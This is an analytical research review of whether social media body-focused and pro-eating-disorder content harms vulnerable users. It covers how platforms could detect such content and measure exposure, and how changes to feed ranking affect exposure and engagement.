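In NEDA's American survey, *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk*, 82% of individuals said they had engaged in disordered eating after seeing body-focused content on social media. Among clinicians, 59% said their clients often or always described worsening symptoms tied to social media. NEDA, an eating disorder charity, surveyed its own community, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the 82% can't be applied to people with eating disorders in general. It does show that the experience is not rare.

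The clearest test would be to reduce people's exposure to this content and see whether they improved. Praet and colleagues cite a trial in which people who gave up social media for a week had fewer eating disorder symptoms than a control group. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful content, because participants gave up everything else on social media too. They also knew they had given it up, and expecting to feel better may have affected the results.

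Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image*, studied 157 women with raised eating disorder symptoms. They gave some of the women four weeks of online training aimed at mechanisms such as comparison, rather than asking them to use social media less, and put the others on a waiting list. Griffiths and colleagues count the trial among emerging evidence that brief strategies like this can help frequent users. But only 84 of the women completed it, and those who found the training useful were probably more likely to stay. If the training works, that would support the proposed mechanisms, though it wouldn't show how much the content harms people who haven't had the training.

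None of this evidence is strong alone, but patients' reports, clinicians' reports and the results of a few short experiments agree, and there is a plausible mechanism. The content probably worsens eating disorders in some people, though nobody yet knows how many or by how much. A platform could find out more by testing a feed with less of this content on volunteers and tracking their symptoms as well as their exposure.

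### Can it cause new cases?

Peebles and colleagues argue that visiting pro-eating-disorder sites is "a later consequence, and not an earlier cause" of eating disorders. On average, the people they surveyed said their eating disorder began at 14 and they first visited such a site at almost 19.

The survey's timing weakens this argument. Participants were 22 on average in 2006, so a typical one turned 14 in about 1998, when there were few such sites and far fewer teenagers were online. Many participants could not have found the content before they became ill. A 13-year-old with a recommendation feed today may see it long before any symptoms appear. The survey does show that eating disorders can start without this content, as family studies also suggest. Barakat and colleagues report that people with an affected relative are 9.6 times as likely to develop bulimia as those without one.

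Researchers have to follow people over time to establish which comes first. *Adolescent girls' Instagram and TikTok use* (Maes and Vandenbosch, 2022) surveyed 229 girls, with an average age of 15, three times over about nine months. Girls who use TikTok heavily may differ from other girls in many lasting ways, so the researchers compared each girl with her own usual level. If TikTok harmed body image, a girl who used it more than usual at one survey should have felt worse about her body than usual at the next.

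They found no such effect for TikTok or Instagram. The only link they found over time ran in the opposite direction, with girls who wanted a thinner body at the second wave using Instagram more at the third. But Griffiths and colleagues call the study highly underpowered, meaning it had too few participants to reliably detect changes within a person. It also measured how much the girls used each app, not what they saw there, which is the suspected cause of harm. Two girls who each spend an hour a day on TikTok can have entirely different feeds.

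*This university's failed TikTok ban revealed a troubling fact* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which Strickland, Medina Fernandez and Keel surveyed 252 female students twice, nine weeks apart, about their symptoms and how much they engaged with TikTok videos about restrictive eating. Students with more symptoms at the start engaged more with these videos later, but those who engaged more at the start did not go on to develop more symptoms.

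This is some evidence that illness leads people to the content more than the content makes them ill. But nine weeks is a short time to develop an eating disorder, and the students reported their viewing from memory. Griffiths and colleagues add that the analysis didn't separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so even the effect it found may not mean that a student's symptoms increased her viewing.

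Partway through the study, the university banned TikTok on its networks and devices. Students who completed the study after the ban reported engaging with about as many of these videos as those who completed it before, probably because they switched to mobile data. Since the ban didn't reduce viewing, it can't serve as a natural experiment on whether less viewing would have reduced symptoms.

A study of new cases would need to be far larger than any of these. Suppose 2% of young women with little exposure to this content develop an eating disorder over two years, compared with 3% of those with a lot of exposure. By the standard rule for sample sizes, detecting that difference would take about 3,900 women in each group. In a high-risk population where the figures were 10% and 15%, it would take about 700 in each. No ethics committee would let researchers show thousands of healthy women pro-anorexia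 videos for two years, so an experiment would have to reduce one group's exposure instead.

Some current prevention trials count new cases of eating disorders. *SMILE body project* describes one that began in May 2025 and includes 300 women aged 15 to 30 who have a psychiatric illness and are dissatisfied with their bodies. Over two years, the researchers will compare how many women develop an eating disorder after an online prevention programme with how many do after writing exercises. They will also record how long the women spend on social media, but the trial can't show whether social media caused any new cases because the researchers aren't assigning anyone to use more or less of it.

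In *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females*, Mento, Silvestri and colleagues (2021) go further than the evidence allows when they conclude that these sites "do not cause eating disorders but can encourage them". The 12 studies they reviewed were mostly surveys and analyses of online posts, which can't show whether the sites cause eating disorders. Griffiths and colleagues are more careful, saying it "remains unclear" whether sustained TikTok use independently worsens symptoms over time.

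### Who is affected most?

The experiments probably leave out many of the people most likely to be harmed. Jett and colleagues screened out women with a history of eating disorders, and Blackburn and Hogg excluded the one participant who disclosed a past diagnosis. In the Newswise release, LaPorte asks readers to imagine the effect on a vulnerable teenager who spends hours on such sites. The effect may well be greater than in the experiments, but a teenager who has already seen hundreds of these posts might also react less to the next one.

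Pooled experiments on media images support the view that vulnerable people react more strongly. Barakat and colleagues report that the average effect of exposure across laboratory experiments was small and not statistically significant, but larger in groups at high risk. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (2002) combined 25 studies and found a clear average effect, with women feeling worse about their bodies after seeing thin models than after seeing average-sized models, plus-size models or objects. According to Blackburn and Hogg, this effect was also stronger in participants more vulnerable to thoughts about thinness.

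The two analyses disagree about the average effect, which is less surprising if the effect depends on who takes part. If only vulnerable women reacted, doubling their share of a study's participants would double the average effect.

Bardone-Cone and Cass, by contrast, looked for characteristics that made some students react more to their mock website and found little. But their participants were undergraduates and may have included too few women at high risk for a difference to show. Detecting a difference in effect between groups also generally takes many more participants than detecting an overall effect.

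It is even less clear how men react, because most studies recruit only women. Kruger and colleagues found 58 studies of TikTok, eating disorders and body image, and most used unrepresentative samples of young women. Ioannidis (2022), in *Digital Hazards for Feeding and Eating*, pooled data on 32,295 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between problematic internet use and eating disorder symptoms, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in symptoms. There was no sign that the correlation differed by gender, but it concerns problematic internet use in general, so it doesn't show that men and women react alike to a pro-anorexia video.

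### What people get from these communities

Many people visit pro-eating-disorder communities for company. In the survey by Peebles and colleagues, 61% of users said they had felt very or extremely supported by the sites in the past month, and about as many said they had found a community of people like themselves. As their main reason for visiting, 37% chose motivation for weight loss and 26% chose support. Only 13% were in treatment, so a website may have been the only place where some of the others discussed their illness.

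Respondents could feel supported by the sites without getting better, and many had also picked up new harmful behaviour from them. Only two of the 1,211 people who gave their main reason for visiting said it was help with recovery. The researchers recruited through the sites themselves, and 44% of respondents strongly supported the pro-eating-disorder movement, so their opinion of the sites was bound to be favourable. But loneliness is a real problem for people with eating disorders, and more than half of the respondents had spent less time with friends in the past month because of their illness.

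Sending people to a recovery site may not replace what they lose. Most of the people surveyed had visited one, but of those who rated the support they got there, only 16% felt very or extremely supported. That figure may understate how supportive recovery sites are, since people who had found one they liked may no longer have been visiting the places where Peebles and colleagues recruited. Still, it suggests that a link to a recovery site isn't enough for many people who are still ill.

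Some of the girls Praet and colleagues interviewed found social media more useful as they recovered. They blocked accounts that made them feel worse, often with guidance from parents or carers, and followed people who had recovered. Their posts made the girls feel less alone and showed them life after the illness. But when a girl was already feeling low, the same posts could make recovery seem out of reach. The girls also valued things unrelated to eating disorders, such as encouraging messages from friends and ideas for clothes or creative projects.

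Some content may improve how people feel about their bodies. Kruger and colleagues report potentially positive effects from videos about body positivity, which encourages people to love their bodies, and body neutrality, which treats appearance as unimportant. But a platform couldn't rely on hashtags to find these videos. In one study they reviewed, about two-thirds of 342 TikTok videos posted under a body positivity hashtag contained no body-positive message.

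## How can the harm be detected when most of the content breaks no rule?

The best way to detect this harm is to compare what vulnerable people see over several weeks with what other users see. Software that checks posts one at a time misses most of it. In Meta's 2023–24 study of teenagers on Instagram, the company's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts that its researchers identified by hand. That figure covers material such as fight videos as well as body-focused posts, and the published results don't give a separate rate for each.

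Meta's researchers called the result "not necessarily surprising", according to Reuters, because the company had only recently begun building an algorithm to detect such content. The existing tools looked for violations of Instagram's rules, so they could have caught every violation and still missed nearly all of the sensitive posts, most of which broke no rule. A company that tracks only violations may see them fall while body-focused posts still make up a tenth of some teenagers' feeds.

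Even a tool designed for these posts would have trouble detecting the harm, which depends on who is watching and how much they have already seen. A classifier, software that sorts posts into categories, gives a workout video the same score whoever is watching and however many they have already watched that day. Total time on the app is no substitute for this information. Kruger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant association between use of short-video apps and body image, although experiments with videos of idealized bodies do find harm.

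### Screening posts

The easiest method is to search for certain words and hashtags. Bickham, Ramirez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *EDTok*, used it to build a dataset of TikTok videos about eating disorders. In a sample of more than 500 videos that matched their search terms, about a fifth were unrelated to the subject. They filtered out irrelevant videos with more keywords and with Gemini, Google's AI model, which left 43,040 videos. Gemini was about 99% accurate at deciding whether a video concerned eating disorders, but it was not used to decide whether the video was harmful.

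Bickham, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Tied In on TikTok*, later used Gemini to sort the same dataset by type and labelled only 1,247 videos, about 3%, as promoting eating disorders. This isn't an estimate for TikTok as a whole, because many of the search terms concerned recovery and TikTok may already have deleted some of the worst videos. But the low share shows that a keyword match reveals little about harm.

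Keywords also miss posts without relevant tags, which made up most of the posts Gerrard sampled on Instagram and Tumblr. For their study of recovery videos, Griffiths and colleagues used software to find hashtags at least 95% similar to known ones, then checked the matches by hand. This catches misspellings but not ordinary words that a community has given a second meaning, and a platform can't block those words without also blocking harmless posts. Even some obvious terms are of little use. Lerman and colleagues dropped "skinny" from their search list because it returned pornography and advertisements.

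A classifier can use both the pictures and the text of a post. In *Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content*, Chancellor, Kalantidis and colleagues (2017) trained one this way on Tumblr posts. They collected about 877,000 photo posts and found only 569 that moderators had removed between June and September 2016. They suggest that platforms rely on users to report violations, and that people who seek out this content rarely do. The classifier caught 85% of the posts that broke Tumblr's rules, with an overall accuracy of 89%.

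The classifier's 89% accuracy is little better than the 88% a program would get by flagging nothing, since the classifier's scores imply that only about 12% of the test posts broke the rules. The scores also imply that only about half of the posts it flagged were violations. That could still be very useful to human moderators, who would find a violation in about one of every two flagged posts they checked, rather than one in eight if they checked posts at random.

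Precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually harmful, falls as harmful posts become rarer. Bickham and colleagues tested Gemini on 200 TikTok videos that other researchers had already labelled. Gemini found 83% of the pro-eating-disorder videos, with a precision of 93%. On a sample from the larger dataset, using the same instructions, its precision was 67%. The lower figure is uncertain, because a random sample of 200 would have contained only about six videos that Gemini labelled as promoting eating disorders. But some drop was likely even if Gemini worked equally well on both sets.

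Suppose a classifier finds 83% of pro-eating-disorder videos and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 1,000 videos of which 26% promote eating disorders, it flags 216 correctly and 15 wrongly, so 94% of its flags are correct. If only 3% promote eating disorders, it flags 25 correctly and 19 wrongly, so only 57% of its flags are correct. A company that tested the classifier on the first set and used it to delete videos from the second would remove far more harmless videos than it expected.

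### Combining pictures, sound and text

*BigTokDetect* (Chu, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on videos that promote "bigorexia", or muscle dysmorphia, in which people become preoccupied with not being muscular enough. The condition mainly affects adolescent boys and young men, whom most research on eating disorder content leaves out. Sixteen specialists, including psychologists, social workers and doctoral candidates, labelled more than 2,200 TikTok videos. The best model correctly sorted 82.9% of the test videos into six categories: body, food, exercise, supplements, masculinity or irrelevant. With 16 finer categories, the best result was 69.0%.

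Models did better when they could use a video's text, pictures and speech together. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.79 with all three, 0.70 with pictures alone, and 0.68 with captions and on-screen text. Supplements were the easiest category, with scores of up to 0.93, because the videos often name particular drugs. Body and exercise videos, the categories closest to eating-disorder-adjacent content, were among the hardest, and the best models scored only about 0.76 on them.

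The 82.9% was measured on a test set with equal numbers of videos from each category, so only a sixth were irrelevant, whereas nearly all the videos in most people's feeds would be. It doesn't mean that a platform could find 82.9% of harmful videos. Chu and colleagues also found the videos by keyword, so they may have missed harmful ones that avoid the usual terms.

AI models have improved a great deal since that test, so a platform could probably do better now. But it would still have to decide whose judgement to train the model on, because experts disagree about how harmful a video is. When two specialists rated the same video for harm on a five-point scale, their ratings differed by more than a point about 31% of the time.

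### When meanings change

A classifier also becomes less accurate as the content changes. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes a video that shows an empty bowl and the word "breakfast" while a slow song about wanting a perfect body plays. Each element is innocent on its own, but someone familiar with pro-eating-disorder communities would recognize the message they convey together. The references change with popular culture. Images of certain pop stars became common in these videos only in the 2020s, so a classifier trained on older posts would have had few examples to learn from.

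Academic research is too slow to keep up, since a study can take more than a year or two to be published. Shaveet and colleagues propose a dataset that researchers would update continuously. People who know the current references, such as those in recovery who still come across unwanted videos, would contribute examples and explain what they mean. Clinicians would then judge whether the videos promote disordered eating. Shaveet and colleagues are building a prototype but haven't reported how accurate a classifier trained on such data would be.

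The earlier dataset that Shaveet, Viranda and Choudhury describe in *EDTT* shows how much work this takes. They combined keyword searches with videos recommended to two new TikTok accounts, to include videos with no telling text. They labelled 120 videos, but only 85 remained after TikTok took down 26 and the researchers couldn't agree on another nine. Relying on people in recovery is also risky, because stopping to examine a harmful video may lead the recommender to show them more.

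A platform can also use its recommender to find new harmful videos, because the recommender can detect that two videos attract the same viewers without interpreting their content. Staff could start with known pro-eating-disorder videos and review new ones that hold the same viewers' attention. They would also find many recovery videos, which often reach the same people, so someone would still have to tell the two kinds apart.

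### Measuring feeds instead of posts

A classifier that is too inaccurate to delete posts may be good enough to compare feeds. In Meta's study, eating-disorder-adjacent posts made up 10.5% of the unhappier teenagers' feeds and 3.3% of the others'. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of these posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag

(0.80 × 10.5%) + (0.05 × 89.5%) = 12.9%

of posts in the first group's feeds, and 7.5% in the second group's. About two-thirds of the posts it flagged in the second group's feeds would be harmless, so deleting them all would be a mistake. But the difference between the groups would still be obvious. If the classifier's errors were similar in both groups, staff could hand-check a sample to learn its error rates, then recover the true shares.

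To make the comparison, the company has to know which users are vulnerable, and it can ask them. Instagram (2024), a set of internal slides filed as a court exhibit, describes a survey the company ran over 12 days in the summer of 2021. The survey asked a random sample of users about bad experiences in the previous week, including whether other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves. Each person answered questions about five of 22 possible problems. An existing survey focused on experiences that violated Instagram's policies, and the new one was meant to cover other causes of distress too.

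Instagram's researchers planned to match the survey answers to records of each person's activity on the app, including how many times in the past week they had viewed posts rated high for "NAC", apparently short for negative appearance comparison. So by 2021, Instagram already had some measure of individual users' exposure to this kind of content, even though its rule-enforcement tools still missed most sensitive content in the later study. The survey also included a "holdout" group, from whom the company had withheld some recent changes intended to improve the app. The researchers could compare this group with everyone else to test whether the changes helped.

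Surveys miss people who don't recognize that they are ill or don't want to say so. In the 2021 survey, only 67.5% of respondents reached the last question. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing ...* (2026). His objection is a good reason not to treat people's opinions about what harmed them as proof of the cause. It applies less to linked surveys, because the company's own records show what teenagers saw even if low mood affected their answers.

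Outside researchers can get similar information through data donation, though only for volunteers. Griffiths and colleagues received TikTok files containing links to the videos each person had been shown, and used software to collect the hashtags and other details. Unlike Meta's survey, this method let them study people who reported a clinical diagnosis, though only 42. People who don't know they are ill, or who won't share their records, are absent from the data.

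Test accounts are quicker and need no volunteers' records. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, a campaign group's study, used five new accounts to check Instagram's protections for teenagers over two weeks. Instagram recommended body image and disordered eating content to four of them. After TikTok banned a hashtag associated with extreme thinness, Media Matters, an American watchdog group, searched for ordinary weight-loss phrases from one new account. Within a few days, pro-eating-disorder videos had filled the account's feed. These tests can show that the problem is possible and that a promised protection has failed at least once, but they use too few accounts to show how often it occurs.

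### Finding vulnerable people

A platform that wants to protect individual users, instead of just measuring the harm, has to work out who is vulnerable. It could use searches, viewing habits or answers to a questionnaire. But since most users aren't vulnerable, even a fairly accurate test would flag more users wrongly than correctly.

Suppose 2% of 100,000 users are vulnerable, and a test has 80% sensitivity (it identifies 80% of them) and 95% specificity (it clears 95% of everyone else).

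| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags, or about 25%, are correct. This is still more than 12 times the rate of vulnerability among all users, so the test is informative, but it would be wrong to treat everyone it flags as ill. It also misses 400 vulnerable people.

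If the test cleared 99% of people who weren't vulnerable, false alarms would fall from 4,900 to 980, and 62% of its flags would be correct. But a stricter test would probably also miss more vulnerable people. The platform could instead give everyone it flagged a second test. If that test were as accurate as the original and its errors were unrelated, it would flag 1,280 vulnerable people and 245 others, so 84% of the final flags would be correct. But the two tests would miss 720 of the 2,000 vulnerable users. And if both relied on viewing habits, they would tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging dietitians or worried parents.

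How accurate the test needs to be depends on what the platform does with the result. Someone wrongly flagged may not notice a few missing diet videos but would notice a message implying that they have an eating disorder. Such a message could also reveal an illness that someone has kept secret, especially if they share a phone with a parent or partner. Some people would find it insulting, as one woman did when she received a helpline message after losing her account.

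### Privacy and targeting

A label is sensitive health information whether or not it is correct. An employee could misuse it, a hacker could steal it, or the company could later use it commercially. A list of people who worry about their bodies would be valuable to companies that sell diet products.

The label, though intended to protect people, could also make the recommender more harmful. If engineers gave it to a model that predicts watch time, the model might learn more quickly that these users linger on dieting videos and show them more.

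Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, estimated in *Designing for Disorder* (2022) that Meta earned $2 million a year from Instagram's network of pro-eating-disorder accounts and $227.9 million from everyone who followed them. The larger figure greatly overstates what Meta would lose by protecting vulnerable users, because many followers may not have an eating disorder, and those who do might still use Instagram if it showed them less of this content. But a company that earns money from these users' attention has some incentive to use a label to keep it.

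Refusing to label users wouldn't give them much privacy, because the recommender already uses their behaviour to predict which posts will hold their attention. Refusing would mainly prevent the company from seeing whom its system harms. Still, an explicit label is easier to copy, sell or misuse than a pattern inside a model. A company could reduce this risk by keeping labels away from its advertising and engagement teams and deleting them after a short time.

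The company can measure the harm by surveying a few thousand volunteers and publishing only group results, without labeling every user. It could also look for feeds with an unusually high share of dieting videos and adjust those feeds, whoever they belong to. This would include some healthy people who like fitness, but the company wouldn't have to guess at anyone's diagnosis.

### Which method would have revealed the harm first?

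The methods differ in what they can show and who can use them:

| Method | Shows what real people saw? | Shows who is vulnerable? | Who can use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and classifiers | Only if applied to viewing records | No | Anyone who can collect posts |
| Survey linked to viewing records | Yes | Partly, from people's own answers | The platform |
| Data donation | Yes, for volunteers | Yes, if they report a diagnosis | Outside researchers |
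| Test accounts | No | No | Almost anyone |

A survey linked to viewing records would probably have revealed the unequal exposure first, and only the platforms could have run one on a large scale. The survey didn't need a new classifier, because Meta's researchers sorted the posts by hand. If every post were independent, about 200 from each group would have been enough to detect a difference as large as the one they found, by the standard rule for sample sizes. Posts from one person's feed tend to be similar, so the researchers would have needed posts from many people, but the 1,149 teenagers in the study were still a tiny fraction of Instagram's users.

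Instagram had the data needed for this comparison by the summer of 2021, two years before Meta began the study that found the threefold difference. By the time that study became public, Griffiths and colleagues had already published their results from donated TikTok records. An earlier comparison would have given the company reason to test a feed with fewer of the posts, though it wouldn't have proved that they caused harm.

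The company had other relevant data. MLex (2026) reported on trial testimony about an internal chat from 2023, in which Instagram employees seemed dismayed as lawyers began removing data on what teenagers saw. One of the figures showed that teenagers saw eating disorder content at 2.5 times the rate adults did. Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me." The figure shows that the company could measure exposure to this content across large groups of users. Because it compares age groups, it doesn't show whether vulnerable teenagers saw more of the content than other teenagers.

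## Which changes to feeds reduce exposure, and what do they cost?

A platform could probably reduce vulnerable users' exposure without losing much engagement by limiting how much body-focused content appears in any one feed. Companies have announced such limits but have published little evidence that they work. The large experiments on changing feeds reported average effects, so they provide clearer evidence of how a change affects engagement than of which users it protects.

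### Controls that users operate

The most common protection is a button that people press to see less of something. Pressing "Show Less" on a Facebook video temporarily lowers its ranking score, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). In October 2025, Facebook also announced a "Not Interested" button. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes this button as a way to help Facebook learn each person's interests faster, which is a different aim from protecting people who are ill.

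Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people with eating disorders try such buttons on TikTok, block creators, report hashtags or refresh their feeds. They warn that nobody has yet validated these strategies and that the old pattern may return. A refresh can clear what the recommender has learned, but someone who still lingers on dieting videos will train it to recommend them again. Test accounts that consistently skipped mental health videos on TikTok were still receiving them a week later.

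*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, most of which said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Default settings have a much larger effect. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

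Among a million typical adults, about 13,000 have a diagnosable eating disorder. If they behaved like Meta's users, an optional filter would reach about 90 of them, and one turned on by default would reach about 4,500. People who are ill may be more likely than others to want a filter, but some won't want one or won't think they need it.

Feedback controls can still help people who never use them, because a platform can learn from those who do. Facebook users gave negative feedback about 0.5% as often as positive feedback. But when the company trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, people rated posts as more worth their time, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. A similar model might learn which dieting videos people reject, though it would learn little from viewers who can't stop watching and never give negative feedback.

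### Limits for teenagers

A platform can also limit repetition, because 50 weight-loss videos in a row might do harm even if a single one does little. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes research on preventing sequences of recommendations from filling up with questionable material, including videos that promote unhealthy behaviour without breaking the platform's rules.

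TikTok said in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting. In November 2023, YouTube announced limits on repeatedly recommending certain videos to teenagers, including those that idealise particular body types or weights. Neither announcement included results for people with eating disorders.

Shrestha and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers created a YouTube profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl. Of 1,000 videos recommended to the profile, 34.4% contained harmful eating disorder content and 63.8% concerned weight loss or eating disorders. The audit didn't compare recommendations with and without YouTube's limits, so it can't show whether the limits helped.

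Instagram has relied more on age settings. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which give under-18s stricter settings by default, and in October 2025 it said these accounts would follow a standard modelled on the PG-13 film rating. Meta's study of unhappy teenagers used data from the 2023–24 school year, before either change, so it doesn't measure their effects. Independent evidence is limited. Most accounts in Accountable Tech's test still received body image and disordered eating content, but the test used only five accounts.

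Meta reportedly halved the age-restricted content that teenagers see, which could be a large improvement, but the figure is an average and most eating-disorder-adjacent posts don't break any rules. Even if body-focused posts had halved for everyone, their share of the posts seen would have fallen from 10.5% to about 5.3% for the unhappier teenagers and from 3.3% to about 1.7% for the others, so the first group would still see about three times as many.

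Capping such posts in each person's feed would narrow the gap in exposure. If Instagram limited them to 5% of any teenager's feed, the unhappier group's average would fall from 10.5% to 5% or less, while many other teenagers would notice no change.

A cap would probably reduce viewing time only slightly. If the unhappier teenagers would have spent 20% longer on the removed posts than on their replacements, their viewing time would fall by about 1%. They made up 19% of Meta's sample, so total viewing would fall by about 0.2%. This estimate leaves out anyone who closed the app sooner because the feed had become less compelling. A cap also covers only the posts that the platform's software recognises as body-focused.

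### Restrictions on advertising

Pinterest's 2021 ban on weight-loss advertising applies to paid posts, so it costs Pinterest advertising revenue but does not restrict what ordinary users post about dieting. People with eating disorders have complained of repeatedly being shown diet advertisements, so the ban may well help them, but Pinterest has not published a measurement of its effect on them.

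Enforcement is a separate problem. Shrestha and colleagues cite a test in which the campaign group Reset Australia submitted pro-eating-disorder advertisements to several platforms, and the platforms' approval systems accepted them.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Platforms can also change the score that orders the feed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of signal that a company can add to predicted engagement. One is a survey question about a particular post, such as whether it was worth the viewer's time. The other is a quality rating, which gives a post the same score whoever is watching. Since people answer very few surveys, the company trains a model on the answers it has and uses it to predict everyone else's. In simplified form:

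new score = engagement score + (w₅ × P(favourable survey answer)) − (w₆ × P(body-focused))

In the earlier example, the comedy clip scored 0.18 and the body-transformation video 0.22 on engagement alone. If the survey weight w₅ is 0.3, and the viewer has a 60% chance of rating the clip favourably and a 40% chance of rating the video favourably, adding only the survey term raises the clip's score to 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the video's to 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.34, so the clip now ranks first.

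But a viewer with anorexia might sincerely want the transformation video. If their chance of a favourable survey answer were 70%, the video would score 0.43 and still rank first. The last term in the formula doesn't depend on what the viewer wants. If w₆ is 0.1 and the software estimates a 90% chance that the video is body-focused, the video loses 0.09. Without the survey term, its score would fall from 0.22 to 0.13, below the clip's. The video's score would also fall for a healthy person who enjoys fitness videos.

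Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports the largest recent test of using survey answers to rank videos. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, trained a model on the answers, and added its predictions to the ranking formula. In a test on more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.8%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's rules fell by 0.3%.

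Meta didn't report results for vulnerable users, and asking people how well a video matches their interests could increase these users' exposure to harmful videos. Someone preoccupied with weight might truthfully answer that a dieting video matches their interests "a great deal". The new ranking term would then add more dieting videos to their feed, even as every published measure improved.

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another survey, in which Meta asks people how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. Adding the predicted answers to a ranking system improved engagement, retention and content quality over 14 days. The survey has a similar weakness as a measure of benefit, because people can expect to come back to something that harms them.

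Asking people what they want to see gets closer to their considered judgement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected about 20 tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. Half came from Twitter's engagement-based feed and half were the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Users rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated the political ones lower (by 0.18).

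The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed. It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, but about as much hostility towards that side. Selecting tweets by stated preference had removed the hostility that bothered people and kept the rest. If an eating disorder shapes someone's preferences, the same method could keep the posts that do the most harm. The researchers only simulated this feed, so they couldn't measure whether people would have used Twitter less.

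The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as recommendation signals "far from pervasive". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used predicted survey answers, but those were among the largest companies.

Ranking by quality ratings avoids relying on what an ill person wants, but the ratings have to cover the relevant harm. Most of the ratings Cunningham and colleagues describe concern clickbait, misinformation or nudity, and an ordinary workout video could pass them all. Pinterest goes further by letting signals such as body type help determine what people see first, according to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets*. Showing a wider range of bodies might weaken the thin ideal, but people would still be looking at bodies.

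### How much use does a platform lose?

Companies often fear that less engaging feeds will drive people away. The results depend heavily on the change:

| Change | Effect on use | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Near-chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Time spent fell 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months | Posts from untrustworthy sources rose 70% and 20% |
| Lower scores for "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, YouTube | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose by three months | None reported |
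| Removing some quality terms, Facebook | Activity rose slightly after a month but was lower after two years | None reported |
| Adding a survey term, Facebook short videos | Engagement rose 5.2% | Fewer low survey ratings |

The first three results come from Cunningham and colleagues and the last from Meta. Abandoning personalised ranking caused large losses and also increased some low-quality content, perhaps because the ranked feed had been filtering it out. Smaller changes caused small losses, which some eventually made up. YouTube's change, for example, would have looked like a loss in a test that ended after three weeks.

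These results are encouraging for efforts to show fewer dieting videos, but they don't settle whether doing so would reduce use of the app. People may come to dislike clickbait and return more often without it, but someone with an eating disorder might use the app less if it stopped showing them what they were preoccupied with. That could be good for the person even if the company counted it as a loss.

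The most thorough independent trial also found small effects on use. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these or to the ordinary feeds for six months. The alternatives were designed mainly to reduce political hostility, for instance by promoting compassionate posts or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives cut use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and raised it by 19 on X.

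Political polarization fell slightly, but the trial found no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). The feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes drove most of this decline. So a feed can improve the outcome its designers chose and worsen another. The trial recruited desktop users through market research firms and wasn't designed to study people with eating disorders. It didn't change the feeds on their phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

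The lack of an effect on well-being is typical. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually change such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. When Instagram hid likes in an experiment, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and general well-being didn't change. But these results can't rule out a large benefit to a small group, because that would barely change the average.

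Cunningham and colleagues make the same point, using the example of a person with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos. They cite work by Singh and colleagues on YouTube's recommender, which aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users rather than the average amount. A platform could likewise judge a change to how it handles dieting videos by its effect on the most exposed users.

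### When the recommender learns from the remedy

A well-meant addition to a feed can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos in 2022 urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised these videos' scores for a random group of users, until each user had received one.

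Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender's estimate of people's interest in celebrities had been too low, and that it began showing them more celebrity content after their reactions raised that estimate. The effect is surprisingly large, given that each person received at most one boosted video and only 18% of the treatment group received any reminder. The platform didn't test a version in which the recommender ignored people's reactions, so Luo and colleagues inferred their explanation from how people's feeds changed.

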